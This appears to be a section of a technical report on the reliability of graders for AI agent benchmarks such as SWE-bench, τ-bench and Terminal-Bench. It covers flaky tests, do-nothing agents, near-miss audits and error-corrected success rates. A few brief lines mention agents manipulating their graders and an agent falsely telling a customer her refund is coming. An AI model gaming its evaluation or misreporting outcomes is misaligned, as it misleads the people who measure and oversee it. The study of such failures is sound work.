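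In practice, test failures are often not independent. If all 50 tests need the same website and never fail for any other reason, they fail together and the grader rejects only 0.1% of correct solutions. Failure rates also differ between tasks, so the formula describes one task's tests better than a whole benchmark.

### What repeated grading has found

Zhang and colleagues graded each patch three times in their deleted-line experiment on SWE-bench Verified. The verdicts changed between runs on two of the 140 tasks, both from SymPy. The human fix passed every time, so the changes must have involved the empty patch or the patch with a deleted line, which means that flaky tests sometimes let wrong work pass on these two tasks. In DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long coding tasks, three reference solutions did not get the same verdict in all three runs.

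Grading the same solution three times usually misses a rare error in the check. If a check rejects a correct solution 5% of the time, there is only a 14% chance that three gradings will disagree. It takes 59 gradings to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one wrong rejection.

Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, regraded far more patches, using 1,929 archived results from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code and uses SWE-bench Verified to choose between versions. They graded each patch three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of one processor. With four processors, only two patches received inconsistent verdicts, both on the same task from Sphinx, a documentation tool. Reducing the processing power changed the majority verdict on only those two patches.

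That is one unstable task in 200 (0.5%), whereas *Large Language Monkeys* found flaky tests in 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite tasks in 2024. The two studies used different tasks and patches, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that SWE-bench's developers have since fixed many unreliable tasks. Both rates are lower than that of MCP-Atlas's model judge, which changed its verdict on 72 of 500 identical inputs (14.4%).

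A verdict can be consistent in every regrading and still differ from the original. This happened with 23 of the 1,929 patches:

- Nine needed tests that fetch a web page, and Ding and colleagues had disconnected the network.
- Seven came from a task whose list of required tests had changed.
- Seven came from a Django task, for reasons the researchers could not determine. These differences disappeared on a second machine.

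The researchers also rebuilt the software images in which the tests run, and this changed the majority verdict on 16 patches. Repeated grading on one machine would not have revealed any of this. The same version of the agent still ranked first, because it had solved 100 of 200 tasks and the runner-up 87.

### How much of a score's variation comes from the agent

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary when an agent repeats a whole benchmark. They ran each of 12 combinations of model, agent program and temperature setting ten times on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and scores varied even at a temperature of zero.

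Runs usually diverged within the first 1% of their text. In one Django task, two runs of the same model at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens. One run then searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole folder and fixed the problem.

Bjarnason and colleagues did not regrade saved patches, so they did not measure how much of this variation came from the grader. The results from Ding and colleagues suggest that the grader's share is small. They found one unstable task in 200, which gives an upper limit of 2.35% of tasks at 95% confidence, or about 12 in 500. If each of those 12 tasks had an even chance of passing, the number that passed would have a standard deviation of √(12 × 0.25), or 1.7 tasks, which is 0.35 points. The scores typically had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so the grader would account for about 5% of their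 variance (0.35² / 1.5²). This is only a rough estimate because the two teams used different patches and machines, and a network failure could affect many tasks at once.

Running the agent more times is therefore the main remedy for unstable scores on this benchmark. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. These run counts give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level.

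### Limits on the machine

The computer's resources can affect both the agent and the grader. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) compares six resource settings on Terminal-Bench 2.0, using the same model and tasks. Under the strictest setting, the system killed a container as soon as it exceeded the resources recommended for the task. The loosest setting had no limit. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under the strictest setting to 0.5% under the loosest, and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points.

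Tripling the recommended resources cut errors to 2.1% but had no clear effect on the success rate, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit cut errors by another 1.6 points but raised the success rate by almost 4 points, because agents could use methods that need more memory. On one statistics task, for example, some models start by installing a large set of Python libraries, and under a tight limit they run out of memory before writing any of the solution.

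The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because the model responded more slowly at busy times, but did not measure this.

These experiments changed the conditions for the whole run, so they do not measure flaky grading. Terminal-Bench runs its tests in the agent's container, so a tight limit might also stop the tests after the agent has finished the task correctly. Saving the container and rerunning only the tests with more memory would show how often this happens.

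Anthropic advises benchmark designers to specify a guaranteed amount of resources for each task and a higher limit at which the system kills the container. It also recommends being sceptical of leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the setups match. Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to reset the time, processor and memory limits in version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, an earlier update fixed eight tasks whose limits kept even reference solutions from finishing consistently.

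### Rerunning and voting

Grading each result several times helps only if the rule for combining the verdicts is sound. The table compares four rules, assuming the gradings are independent. The correct solution is the earlier one with 50 tests, which a single grading rejects 4.9% of the time. The wrong solution passes a single grading 20% of the time.

| Rule | Correct solution rejected | Wrong solution accepted |
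|---|---|---|
| One grading | 4.9% | 20% |
| Pass if any of three gradings passes | 0.01% | 49% |
| Pass if at least two of three pass | 0.7% | 10% |
| Pass if all three pass | 13.9% | 0.8% |

Under a "pass if any rerun passes" rule, a rerun can only turn a fail into a pass. This almost eliminates false failures, but it also makes success rates rise with the number of reruns, even if the agents' work stays the same. With ten gradings, the wrong solution in the table would pass 89% of the time. The rule also favours code that works only intermittently, such as the patches with unsorted sets. Regrading only the failures is similarly biased under a majority rule, because lucky passes are never regraded.

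Ding and colleagues mention a training pipeline that retries a failed reference solution up to ten times. If a task's tests accepted its reference solution only 20% of the time, the task would still qualify about nine times in ten. An agent training on it would usually receive no reward for correct work.

A majority vote reduces both errors in the table, but it raises the error rate when a single grading is wrong more than half the time. If each of 1,000 tests fails spuriously 0.1% of the time, one grading rejects a correct solution 63% of the time and a majority of three rejects it 69% of the time. Taking a majority for each test and then requiring every test to pass works better. A given test has about a three in a million chance of failing at least twice in three runs, so the grader would reject the correct solution only about 0.3% of the time.

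Requiring work to pass every time it is graded makes sense when the work has to be reliable. A refund program that works only two times out of three is not good enough, but a majority vote would often pass it.

### Removing tests and fixing the environment

A benchmark can quarantine a flaky test, meaning the test still runs but no longer affects the verdict. This is safe only if other tests cover the same requirement. If the quarantined test is the only one that checks the requested fix, an empty patch will pass.

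Dropping the whole task avoids that problem but changes the benchmark. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The other 16 do not run reliably on its machines, typically because their tests need network access or their software versions conflict. OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 but all 500 for later models. The effect on scores is probably small. Epoch AI calculates that leaving out its 16 tasks would change GPT-5 Mini's score on the official leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%.

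The timing of removing unstable tasks also matters. Ding and colleagues tested whether grading without network access makes SWE-bench Pro reject accepted patches. Two patches each failed one of three offline gradings, which could have looked like an effect of disconnecting the network, but a reference solution crashed with the same error when it had everything it needed. Their rules required every reference run to pass, so they had to call the result inconclusive. They suggest running the reference solution many times and excluding unstable tasks before making any comparison. The result then applies only to the remaining tasks.

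Pinning the environment means fixing the software versions, clock, random seeds and any outside data that the tests use. This addresses most causes of flaky checks, but it can replace occasional false failures with permanent ones. Ding and colleagues selected 11 tasks in which the human fix changed the version of a software library. They then graded other accepted patches offline, with only the libraries that the human fix needed. The human fix passed on all 11, but 6 of the 15 other patches failed every time because they needed different versions, and all six passed once those versions were available. The researchers chose these tasks because the problem was likely to occur in them, so 6 in 15 is not a typical rate. Someone who pins an environment should still test it with several different correct solutions, because the human fix alone would not have revealed the problem.

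## Testing the grader with do-nothing, reference and altered solutions

Repeated grading shows whether a verdict is stable, but a stable verdict can still be wrong. To test whether it is right, a benchmark author can grade work already known to be correct or incorrect. Zhang and colleagues build such work from each task's reference solution, so nobody has to read an agent's runs.

### The procedure

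The procedure has six steps:

1. Grade the reference solution, which must pass.
2. Grade a do-nothing run, which must fail.
3. Grade near-misses, made by removing one step from the reference solution or moving one value to a neighbouring one. All of them must fail.
4. Grade harmless variants, made by adding something that changes nothing, such as an extra lookup. All of them must pass.
5. Delete one check from the grader and grade everything again. At least one verdict must change.
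6. Grade everything three times with the original grader. No verdict may change.

Suppose the grader for the refund task checks the status of order 1001 and the gift card balance. The table shows the verdicts from the full grader and from the grader with one check deleted.

| Solution | Right verdict | Full grader | Status check deleted | Balance check deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | pass | pass | pass | pass |
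| Do-nothing run | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Near-miss: no refund | fail | fail | fail | **pass** |
| Near-miss: no cancellation | fail | fail | **pass** | fail |
| Near-miss: refund of 79 dollars | fail | fail | fail | **pass** |
| Harmless variant: extra lookup | pass | pass | pass | pass |

The fifth step tests the set of solutions more than the grader. Deleting either check changes at least one verdict, so these solutions test both checks. Without the "no cancellation" row, deleting the status check would change no verdict, and the author would have no evidence that this check works.

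This grader passes every testing step but would still accept a run that also deleted the customer's coupon. Removing a step from the solution or altering a value never adds an unrequested change, so the author also needs to test an altered solution that makes an extra write. The other testing steps have gaps too.

| Step | Grader error it exposes | Grader error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reference must pass | Rejecting the expected solution | Rejecting other correct solutions |
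| Do-nothing run must fail | Passing a run with no work in it | Passing partial or wrong work |
| Near-misses must fail | Ignoring a required step or value | Passing mistakes unlike the near-misses |
| Harmless variants must pass | Insisting on one exact sequence of steps | Rejecting a different but correct final state |
| Deleting a check must change a verdict | Containing a check that has no effect | Lacking a check for some requirement |
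| Repeats must agree | Changing its verdict often | Changing it rarely, or being wrong every time |

People still have to check any unexpected verdict, because the problem may be in the altered solution rather than the grader. For example, most of the altered files that Terminal-Bench's tests accepted turned out to meet the task's requirements.

The first two steps catch different errors, so a grader that passes one can still fail the other. Zhang and colleagues had a model write new graders for 33 Terminal-Bench tasks. These graders correctly rejected the do-nothing run on 97% of the tasks but accepted the reference solution on only 45%.

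One airline task in τ²-bench shows how a grader can reject correct work in this way. The customer books a basic-economy flight and wants to use her free baggage allowance, which is one bag under the airline's policy. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote a grader for the task without seeing the policy. It inferred that the allowance was zero because no basic-economy booking in the database had any bags. The grader therefore rejects a correct booking with one bag. It also rejects the do-nothing run, as it should, so only grading a correct run exposes the mistake.

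### The agent that did nothing on τ-bench

Zhu and colleagues tested τ-bench with an agent that immediately returns an empty response. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o passed 35% of the airline tasks. The original release by Yao and colleagues had 50 airline and 115 retail tasks, so the do-nothing agent's rates correspond to 19 airline and 7 retail tasks.

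In one of the airline tasks, a customer asks to cancel a flight and get a refund. A correct agent looks up the ticket, finds that it is non-refundable and refuses, so the database should end unchanged. The task also doesn't require the reply to contain any particular strings, so an empty response passes even though the agent never looked up the ticket.

A second trivial agent, which outputs the entire database, passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. That is one more airline task and four more retail tasks than the do-nothing agent passed. The additional passes come from tasks whose required text appears somewhere in the data.

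τ-bench also reports pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. The do-nothing agent gets the same verdicts every time, so it scores 38% on the airline tasks for any k. An agent that had an 80% chance of passing each task would score only 17% at k = 8 (0.8⁸), if its attempts were independent. A measure meant to reward reliability thus makes the do-nothing agent look even better.

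The totals of 38% and 35% do not show which kinds of task each agent passed. GPT-4o may have passed many tasks that required a booking or a cancellation and failed some of the refusal tasks by giving in to the customer, so the comparison does not show that it was useless.

WebArena had a similar fault. Its model judge accepted an empty reply for tasks with the expected answer "N/A", so an agent could pass them without declaring them impossible.

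### Repairing the refusal tasks

τ-bench's maintainers released corrected task sets in March 2026 with version 1.0.0 of the current framework. Zhang and colleagues audited the framework's airline tasks together with its banking tasks, which were new in that version. They still found 23 airline tasks where a do-nothing run gets full marks.

Correcting the tasks may have created some of these passes. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, part of an agent leaderboard, keeps 26 of the original 50 airline tasks and leaves out those with known faults. One of those faults is a reference answer that cancels a flight when the policy forbids it. Correcting that answer makes an unchanged database the right final state, which a do-nothing run can match.

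A more effective fix is to require some evidence of work. Zhu and colleagues recommend measuring the process as well as the outcome. τ²-bench's grader can already check for expected tool calls, but those calls don't count towards the score in the refusal tasks. If the ticket lookup counted, the do-nothing run would fail. An agent that looked up the ticket and then falsely told the customer her refund was on its way would still pass, so the grader would also have to check the reply.

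Another repair is to combine a forbidden request with a permitted one, as the task with the free bag does. The customer also wants to remove a passenger from an existing reservation, which the policy does not allow. The agent has to leave that reservation alone and make the new booking. A do-nothing run fails because there is no new booking, and an agent that removes the passenger fails because the old reservation has changed. The database is enough to detect both failures, but it does not show whether the agent explained its refusal or ignored the forbidden request.

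### The audit of τ²-bench

Zhang and colleagues applied the procedure to 146 airline and banking tasks in τ²-bench. They generated the near-misses and harmless variants automatically from each task's list of reference actions and ran each one in a fresh copy of the environment.

| Result | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full discriminating power: the grader gave the right verdict on every solution | 89 | 61% |
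| The grader rejected the do-nothing run but accepted at least one near-miss | 33 | 23% |
| The reference solution changes nothing in the database | 24 | 16% |

In the second group, the grader caught an average of 53% of each task's near-misses. The researchers conclude that an agent that skips a required step or gets a value off by one is accepted about half the time on these tasks. That is true only if agents' mistakes resemble the near-misses. Some accepted near-misses may also be less serious than they sound. For example, leaving out a lookup doesn't change the final database, and an agent might already have the information from an earlier call.

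All 24 tasks in the third group are airline tasks, and their scores do not depend on expected calls. In 23 of them, the agent's messages do not have to contain any particular information either, so the do-nothing run gets full marks.

The grader accepted every harmless variant, but this is weak evidence that it rarely rejects correct work. An extra lookup, for example, leaves the database unchanged, so a database comparison would accept it. A harder test would use a variant that ends in a different but also correct state, such as a meeting booked at another free time. A person would usually have to write such a variant, because a program cannot easily derive it from the reference solution.

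Hidden tests have similar gaps. In DeepSWE, the reference patch still got full marks on 36 of 106 tasks with one block of its changes removed.

### One near-miss worked through

In a banking task from τ²-bench, a customer, Yuki Nakamura, asks whether she has spent enough on her credit card to have the annual fee refunded. A correct agent verifies her identity, checks her transactions and tells her she qualifies. The final database must also contain her application for another card.

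Zhang and colleagues took a correct run and removed two messages, the call that records the identity check and its result. The agent still asks for Nakamura's details, and she still gives her date of birth and address. The application is still in the final database, and the only difference there is the missing record of the identity check.

The researchers graded this near-miss with τ²-bench's own grader and with two graders written by a model.

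| Solution | τ²-bench's grader | Model-written grader that accepts dialogue as proof | Model-written grader that requires the database record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct run | pass | pass | pass |
| Same run without the identity record | fail | **pass** | fail |
| Do-nothing run | fail | fail | fail |

The grader in the middle column accepts either a new record in the database or a conversation in which the agent asks for identity details and the customer gives them. The near-miss passes because it includes such a conversation. All three graders judge the correct run and the do-nothing run correctly, so those two tests would not have revealed the problem.

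The agent asked the customer for her details and got them, but this does not show that it verified her by comparing the date of birth she gave with the one on file. A bank may also need the record later to prove that the check took place.

### When the reference solution fails

A failed reference solution does not necessarily mean the grader is bad. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Zhang and colleagues found that the reference solution failed the task's own tests on 22 of 66 tasks and got no verdict on 10 more. One other task's environment did not build. They excluded all 33 tasks from their audit and counted none of them as a grader defect.

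They did so because a correct reference solution can fail a sound test when the auditors' machine differs from the author's, for example in memory, network access or library versions. Terminal-Bench (2026) describes such problems in an earlier version of the benchmark. After its maintainers changed 28 tasks for version 2.1, agents' pass rates rose most on tasks where failures had come from outdated dependencies and other drift, unsuitable resource limits, or mistakes in the task specification.

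An auditor can usually narrow down the cause:

- Read the error. A timeout or a missing package points to the environment, while a wrong value points to the reference or the grader.
- Run the reference again with more time and memory, and with network access if the task allows it.
- Run it on the benchmark author's own setup. If it passes there, the auditor's environment is probably at fault.

Excluding the tasks avoids blaming the grader unfairly, but it leaves half of the benchmark's graders untested. The excluded tasks could have more or fewer defects than the tested ones.

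Why a reference solution fails matters less to a team that only wants to measure an agent. If the reference solution fails on the team's machines, a correct agent may fail too. In Zhang and colleagues' environment, an agent that reproduced every reference solution exactly would have passed only 33 of the 66 tasks. A team should run the reference solutions on its own machines first and publish how many passed.

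### Reporting trivial agents beside real ones

Zhu and colleagues recommend publishing the results of trivial agents with every benchmark. Of the ten benchmarks they assessed, only GAIA had published anything similar, the results of a search engine. Reporting these results takes little work. In their sample report for BIRD, a benchmark of database queries, they use only two sentences to say that they ran a do-nothing agent and it scored 0%.

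A trivial agent's score is useful only if it comes from the same tasks and grader as the real agents' scores. A do-nothing agent is the obvious choice. Benchmark authors should also run an agent that outputs all the data it can find if the grader searches the reply for a string, and one that always gives up if the benchmark includes infeasible tasks.

Subtracting the do-nothing score from an agent's score does not correct it reliably. On τ-bench's airline tasks, this would give the GPT-4o agent a score of −3%. The method also fails when the result is positive, as the following table shows for two invented agents on the same 50 tasks.

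| | Agent A | Agent B | Do-nothing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed, of the 19 tasks that need no action to pass | 19 | 9 | 19 |
| Passed, of the other 31 tasks | 11 (35%) | 21 (68%) | 0 |
| **Passed, of all 50 tasks** | **30 (60%)** | **30 (60%)** | **19 (38%)** |
| Score after subtracting 38 points | 22% | 22% | 0% |

Subtraction gives A and B the same result, although B is far better at the tasks that require a change to the database. Rescaling the result does not help. If s is the agent's score and b is the do-nothing score, the usual correction for guessing is

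(s − b) / (1 − b),

which gives 35% for both agents. That is correct for A, because A passed all 19 of the tasks that the do-nothing agent passed. It is wrong for B, which failed 10 of them, perhaps by making changes that the policy forbids.

Subtraction also treats a pass as worthless if a do-nothing agent could also have got it. Agent A may have looked up every ticket and refused politely, in which case it earned all 19 passes, or it may have crashed 19 times. The grader cannot distinguish these cases, so no adjustment to the total can separate them. It is better to report the first two rows of the table separately, with a note that the first is hard to interpret.

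### Wrong answers that nobody tried

A grader can give the right verdict on every solution in the set and still accept an obvious wrong answer. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent receives protein sequences and must list the positions of certain cysteines, a type of amino acid. Zhang and colleagues tested a model-written grader on seven solutions to this task, and it graded all seven correctly. One was the reference, three contained no answer (including the do-nothing run), and three were damaged copies of the reference's answer file.

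But it checks only the format of the answer and whether each listed position holds a cysteine. It would therefore accept a well-formed list of the wrong cysteines, which an agent that misunderstood the task might well submit. Testing it with a near-miss that replaced one correct cysteine with a wrong one would have exposed this gap. The official test accepts only the exact answer, so it does not have the same gap.

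Zhang and colleagues therefore treat their procedure as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a grader. Agents can also manipulate their graders, and solutions derived from a reference do not test for this. When someone finds a new false pass, the author can add that solution to the set as another near-miss and check that the repaired grader and later versions reject it.

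## How grader strictness changes reported success rates

False passes raise a success rate and false failures lower it. If you know how often a grader makes each mistake, you can calculate how far the reported rate is from the true one. This difference also depends on how often the agent actually succeeds.

### The error equation

Let *s* be the true success rate, the share of runs in which the agent's work is correct, and *r* the reported rate, the share that the grader passes. The false-pass rate *a* is the share of wrong runs that pass, and the false-failure rate *b* is the share of correct runs that fail. Passes come from both kinds of run, so

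r = s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a.

Suppose an agent does 60 of 100 tasks correctly. A grader that rejects 10% of correct work and accepts 5% of wrong work passes 54 of the 60 correct runs and 2 of the 40 wrong ones, so it reports a 56% success rate.

Solving for s gives

s = (r − a) / (1 − a − b),

which recovers the true rate in the example, since (0.56 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.60. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

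The correction becomes unreliable when a + b is close to 1, because the grader then passes wrong work almost as often as correct work. If a and b are both 45%, the denominator is 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in r becomes an error of ten points in s. If a + b is exactly 1, every agent gets the same score regardless of its true success rate.

It can also mislead when a and b come from other agents or other tasks. Graders make more mistakes on some tasks than on others, and a new agent may work in a way that triggers mistakes older agents did not. An impossible result is one warning sign. For example, if a is 8.5% and an agent scores 5%, the agent's estimated true success rate is negative.

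### Datacurve's error rates for SWE-bench Pro

In 2026, Datacurve, the company behind the DeepSWE benchmark, estimated how often the tests in SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE grade patches wrongly. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and ran ten model configurations three times on each task. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem. SWE-bench Pro's tests rejected correct implementations 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. For DeepSWE, the rates were 1.1% and 0.3%.

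This wording suggests that the 24% is a share of the correct patches and the 8.5% a share of the wrong ones, as the equation requires. On that reading, the share of all trials that were misgraded would be a weighted average of the two rates, so it could not exceed 24%. But the website Noqta reports that the tests misgraded roughly a third of all trials. That is close to the sum of the two rates, 32.5%, which would be the right total if both were shares of all trials. Noqta may instead have added two percentages that have different denominators.

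The corrected success rate depends on the denominators of the error rates. Suppose the tests passed half of the audited trials. If the false-failure rate is a share of correct patches and the false-pass rate is a share of wrong ones, the true success rate is (0.50 − 0.085) / 0.675, or about 61%. If both are shares of all trials, it is 50 − 8.5 + 24, or 65.5%. The second calculation works only for the audited trials as a group, because the share of trials that are false failures depends on how many patches were correct. The examples below use the first reading, which is more natural but unconfirmed.

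There are other reasons to treat the rates as rough. Thirty tasks, ten configurations and three runs make 900 trials per benchmark, but Noqta gives 789 for SWE-bench Pro and 735 for DeepSWE. A single overspecified test can reject correct patches from all ten configurations, so much of the 24% may come from a handful of tasks. The model judge can also mistake a faulty patch for a correct one, and the audit then records a false failure even though the tests were right. Datacurve has an interest in the result, which favours its own benchmark. OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken makes a high false-failure rate plausible, but it counts tasks rather than patches and includes some faults that cause false passes.

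### A floor for weak agents and a ceiling for strong ones

The table applies a = 8.5% and b = 24% to agents of different ability.

| True success rate | Reported success rate | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.5% | +8.5 |
| 20% | 22.0% | +2.0 |
| 40% | 35.5% | −4.5 |
| 60% | 49.0% | −11.0 |
| 80% | 62.5% | −17.5 |
| 100% | 76.0% | −24.0 |

An agent that gets everything wrong still scores a, and a perfect agent scores only 1 − b. The two errors cancel when s = a / (a + b), which here is 26%. A grader that makes many mistakes can therefore give the right score for one agent and the wrong score for a better or worse one.

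Which error is more urgent to fix also depends on how often the agent is right. Lowering the false failure rate b by 10 points raises the score of an agent that is right 90% of the time by 9 points, but raises the score of one that is right 10% of the time by only 1. Lowering the false pass rate by 10 points reduces their scores by 1 and 9 points respectively. False failures therefore matter more as agents improve, even if the grader doesn't change.

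The errors also shrink the measured gaps between agents' success rates. With these error rates, every true gap is multiplied by 1 − a − b, or 0.675, so a 20-point gap is measured as 13.5 points. Telling two agents apart with the same confidence then takes roughly 2.2 times as many runs (1 / 0.675²).

Noqta reports that the best and worst models were about 70 points apart on DeepSWE and about 30 points apart on SWE-bench Pro. Datacurve's error rates would shrink a 70-point gap only to about 47, so the rest of the difference must have another cause, such as the choice of tasks or error rates that differ between models.

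### Expert labels for web agents

Measuring a and b directly requires someone to decide which runs were actually correct. In *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had six experts review 1,302 runs by four agents on five web benchmarks, including WebArena. They compared the experts' labels with the results of each benchmark's official checks.

On the 1,106 runs in the test set, the official checks had a recall of 55.9% and a precision of 83.8%. Recall is the share of correct runs that pass, so b, the share that fail, is 44.1%. Precision is the share of passes that are correct, so calculating a, the share of wrong runs that pass, also requires the numbers of correct and wrong runs. The published success rates imply that about 295 runs were correct and 811 were wrong. The checks passed about 165 of the correct runs and about 32 of the wrong ones, so a is roughly 4%. The reported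 success rate was therefore about 18%, compared with a true rate of 27%.

Some of the false failures came from exact matching. In one task, an agent had to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. It answered with a full sentence naming Acadia National Park, and the check rejected the answer because only the park's name is accepted.

These labels also make it possible to test the correction formula. The last column of the table shows each agent's reported score after correction with the pooled error rates, a = 4% and b = 44.1%.

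| Agent | Experts | Official checks | Estimate from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.0% | 20.4% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 31.3% | 16.3% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 22.3% | 19.5% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3, without the visual tasks | 17.0% | 13.3% | 18% |

The formula works well for Claude and Llama but is 7 to 8 points off for the other two, too low for GPT-4o and too high for Qwen. It also keeps Qwen ahead of GPT-4o, whereas the experts put GPT-4o well ahead. No single pair of error rates could fix this, because the formula always preserves the order of the scores. The checks' error rates must therefore have differed between the two agents. On WebArena's 78 test tasks, the experts accepted 33 of GPT-4o's runs and the checks passed 20. For Qwen, the experts accepted 26 and the checks passed 23.

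Experts also disagree with each other. A second expert agreed with the first on 89.3% of GPT-4o's WebArena runs, so a seven-task lead on that benchmark alone is weak evidence. Across all five benchmarks, the experts judged GPT-4o to be ahead by 27 tasks out of 300, which is stronger evidence.

A few grading errors can change how agents rank on a small benchmark. In the 16 test tasks from WorkArena, a set of office tasks, the official checks passed no incorrect runs and rejected only three correct ones, all of them Claude's. The experts had ranked Claude first with 11 successful tasks, but the checks credited it with 8, which tied it with GPT-4o and put it behind the other two agents.

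Lù and colleagues also tried GPT-4o as a judge. Its precision of 69.8% and recall of 83.1% correspond to about 156 mistakes, compared with about 162 for the official checks. But about two-thirds of the judge's mistakes were false passes, while four-fifths of the checks' mistakes were false failures. The judge therefore reported an overall success rate of about 32%, 14 points higher than the checks did for the same runs. It overstated every agent's overall rate but ranked the four agents in the same order as the experts did.

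### Regrading with a corrected or stricter check

A change in score shows the effect of the grader only if everything else stays the same. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench and later 95%. Part of the increase came from fixing problems with the grader and the tasks. For example, the original grader rejected "96.12" because the reference was 96.124991, and some tasks had ambiguous instructions or results that nobody could reproduce exactly. But the later run also used different agent software, which placed fewer constraints on the model.

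Sayash Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton, who run the benchmark's leaderboard, reported that the model scored 78% when they replaced their own agent software with Claude Code, and 95% after they also corrected the grading. The change of software therefore accounts for about 36 points of the rise from 42% to 95%, and the grading corrections account for about 17.

That split depends on the order of the changes. If the 17 points were all false failures, the old grader rejected about 18% of correct runs. If it rejected the weaker agent's correct runs at the same rate, correcting the grading first would have raised that agent's score from 42% to only about 51%. That gain is about half as large because the weaker agent had fewer correct runs for the grader to reject.

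*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) compares a lenient and a strict grader on the same runs. Its 555 tasks involve customer records, orders and payments. Each task specifies its own checks, which can cover the agent's reply, its tool calls, the order of those calls and the final state. A run passes only if it meets every check specified for its task.

Of the 555 tasks, 402 have a requirement for the reply, and Gemini 3.8 Flash met it in 371. A grader that checked only replies would also pass the 153 tasks without such a requirement, for a total of 524 (94.4%). With all the checks, the model passed 464 (83.6%). For the four systems the researchers analysed this way, grading only the reply raised the success rate by 10.5 to 11.0 percentage points. Most of the difference came from checking the agents' actions, which alone removed 45 to 50 passes per system.

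In one of these runs, the agent made a $15.50 purchase twice. The run passed the checks on the agent's reply, its actions and their order, so a grader that checked only the reply would have passed it. It failed the state check because the customer's loyalty balance was 310 points instead of 155.

The stricter score may be wrong, because an agent that reached the right result with a different tool could fail an action check. Checks on expected actions apply to 529 tasks, while checks on the final state apply to 200. Banerjee and colleagues confirmed that a reference solution can reach the required state in each task, but they list human and expert validation among their planned extensions. Gemini's 60 lost passes are therefore an upper limit on how many incorrect attempts the lenient grader accepted.

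### When rankings change

If a and b are the same for every agent and a + b is below 1, grading errors change the scores and shrink the gaps between agents, but better agents still score higher, apart from chance.

A grader can change the order of two agents only if it favours one of them. If false passes are rare enough to ignore, an agent's reported score is its true score times the share of its correct work that the grader accepts. On WebArena, the experts gave GPT-4o 42.3% and Qwen 33.3%. Qwen would score higher if the grader's acceptance rate for GPT-4o's correct runs fell below 79% of its rate for Qwen's (33.3 / 42.3). The closer the true scores, the smaller the difference in acceptance rates needed to reverse the order. If one agent's true success rate were twice its rival's, the grader would have to accept its correct work less than half as often.

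A grader can reject one agent's correct work more often than another's. This can happen to an agent that answers in full sentences when the grader expects only a name, or to one whose fixes use a different design from the developers'. An agent whose model saw the benchmark's solutions in training may pass overspecified tests by reproducing details that the task never states.

In CRM-Agent-Bench, the stricter grading lowered the scores of all four systems by nearly the same amount. The drops differed by at most 0.5 points, or about three tasks. A difference that small could still reorder the top of the leaderboard, where eight systems are within 2.9 points of each other and three are tied. But systems that close also change places when the grader stays the same. In three rounds of runs, GPT-5.5 was joint fifth, joint second and third.

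### Partial credit

A designer can also make a grader less strict by giving partial credit for unfinished work. Suppose each task has ten requirements and an agent meets each one with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. The agent averages 90% with partial credit but passes only 35% of tasks (0.9¹⁰) when it must meet every requirement. If the probability rises to 95%, the partial-credit score goes up by 5 points and the pass rate by 25.

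Agent-Diff, the benchmark of office tasks, publishes both measures for each model. The table shows some of its results for agents without documentation.

| Model | Score with partial credit | Rank | Tasks passed outright | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 88.1 | 1 | 76% | 1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 79.2 | 3 | 65% | 4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 74.9 | 5 | 52% | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.8 | 6 | 67% | 3 |
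| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.3 | 8 | 50% | 8 |

Grok and Gemini have nearly the same partial score, well within the margin of error, but Gemini finished far more tasks. A company that needs complete work would prefer Gemini, though a company whose staff check and finish everything might see little difference.

Claude Haiku's partial score is lower than its pass rate. This is possible only because tasks with more requirements count for more in the partial score, which lowers the score of a model that mostly passes tasks with few requirements.

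The choice of measure can affect whether an experiment finds a clear improvement. When Pysklo and colleagues gave agents documentation for the service they used, pass rates rose by an average of 7.0 points, with strong evidence of an improvement. The partial score rose by only 2.4 points, which could have been due to chance. The researchers suggest that documentation helps agents finish simpler tasks but helps less with tasks that have many requirements.

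A benchmark can also be stricter by requiring an agent to complete a group of related tasks before any of them count. Trivedi and colleagues (2024) group the tasks in their AppWorld benchmark into scenarios of three variants and count a scenario only if the agent completes all three. Their best agent with GPT-4o completed 48.8% of the ordinary test tasks but only 32.1% of the scenarios. If its successes had been independent, it would have completed about 12% of the scenarios, so it evidently tended to solve all the variants of a scenario or none.

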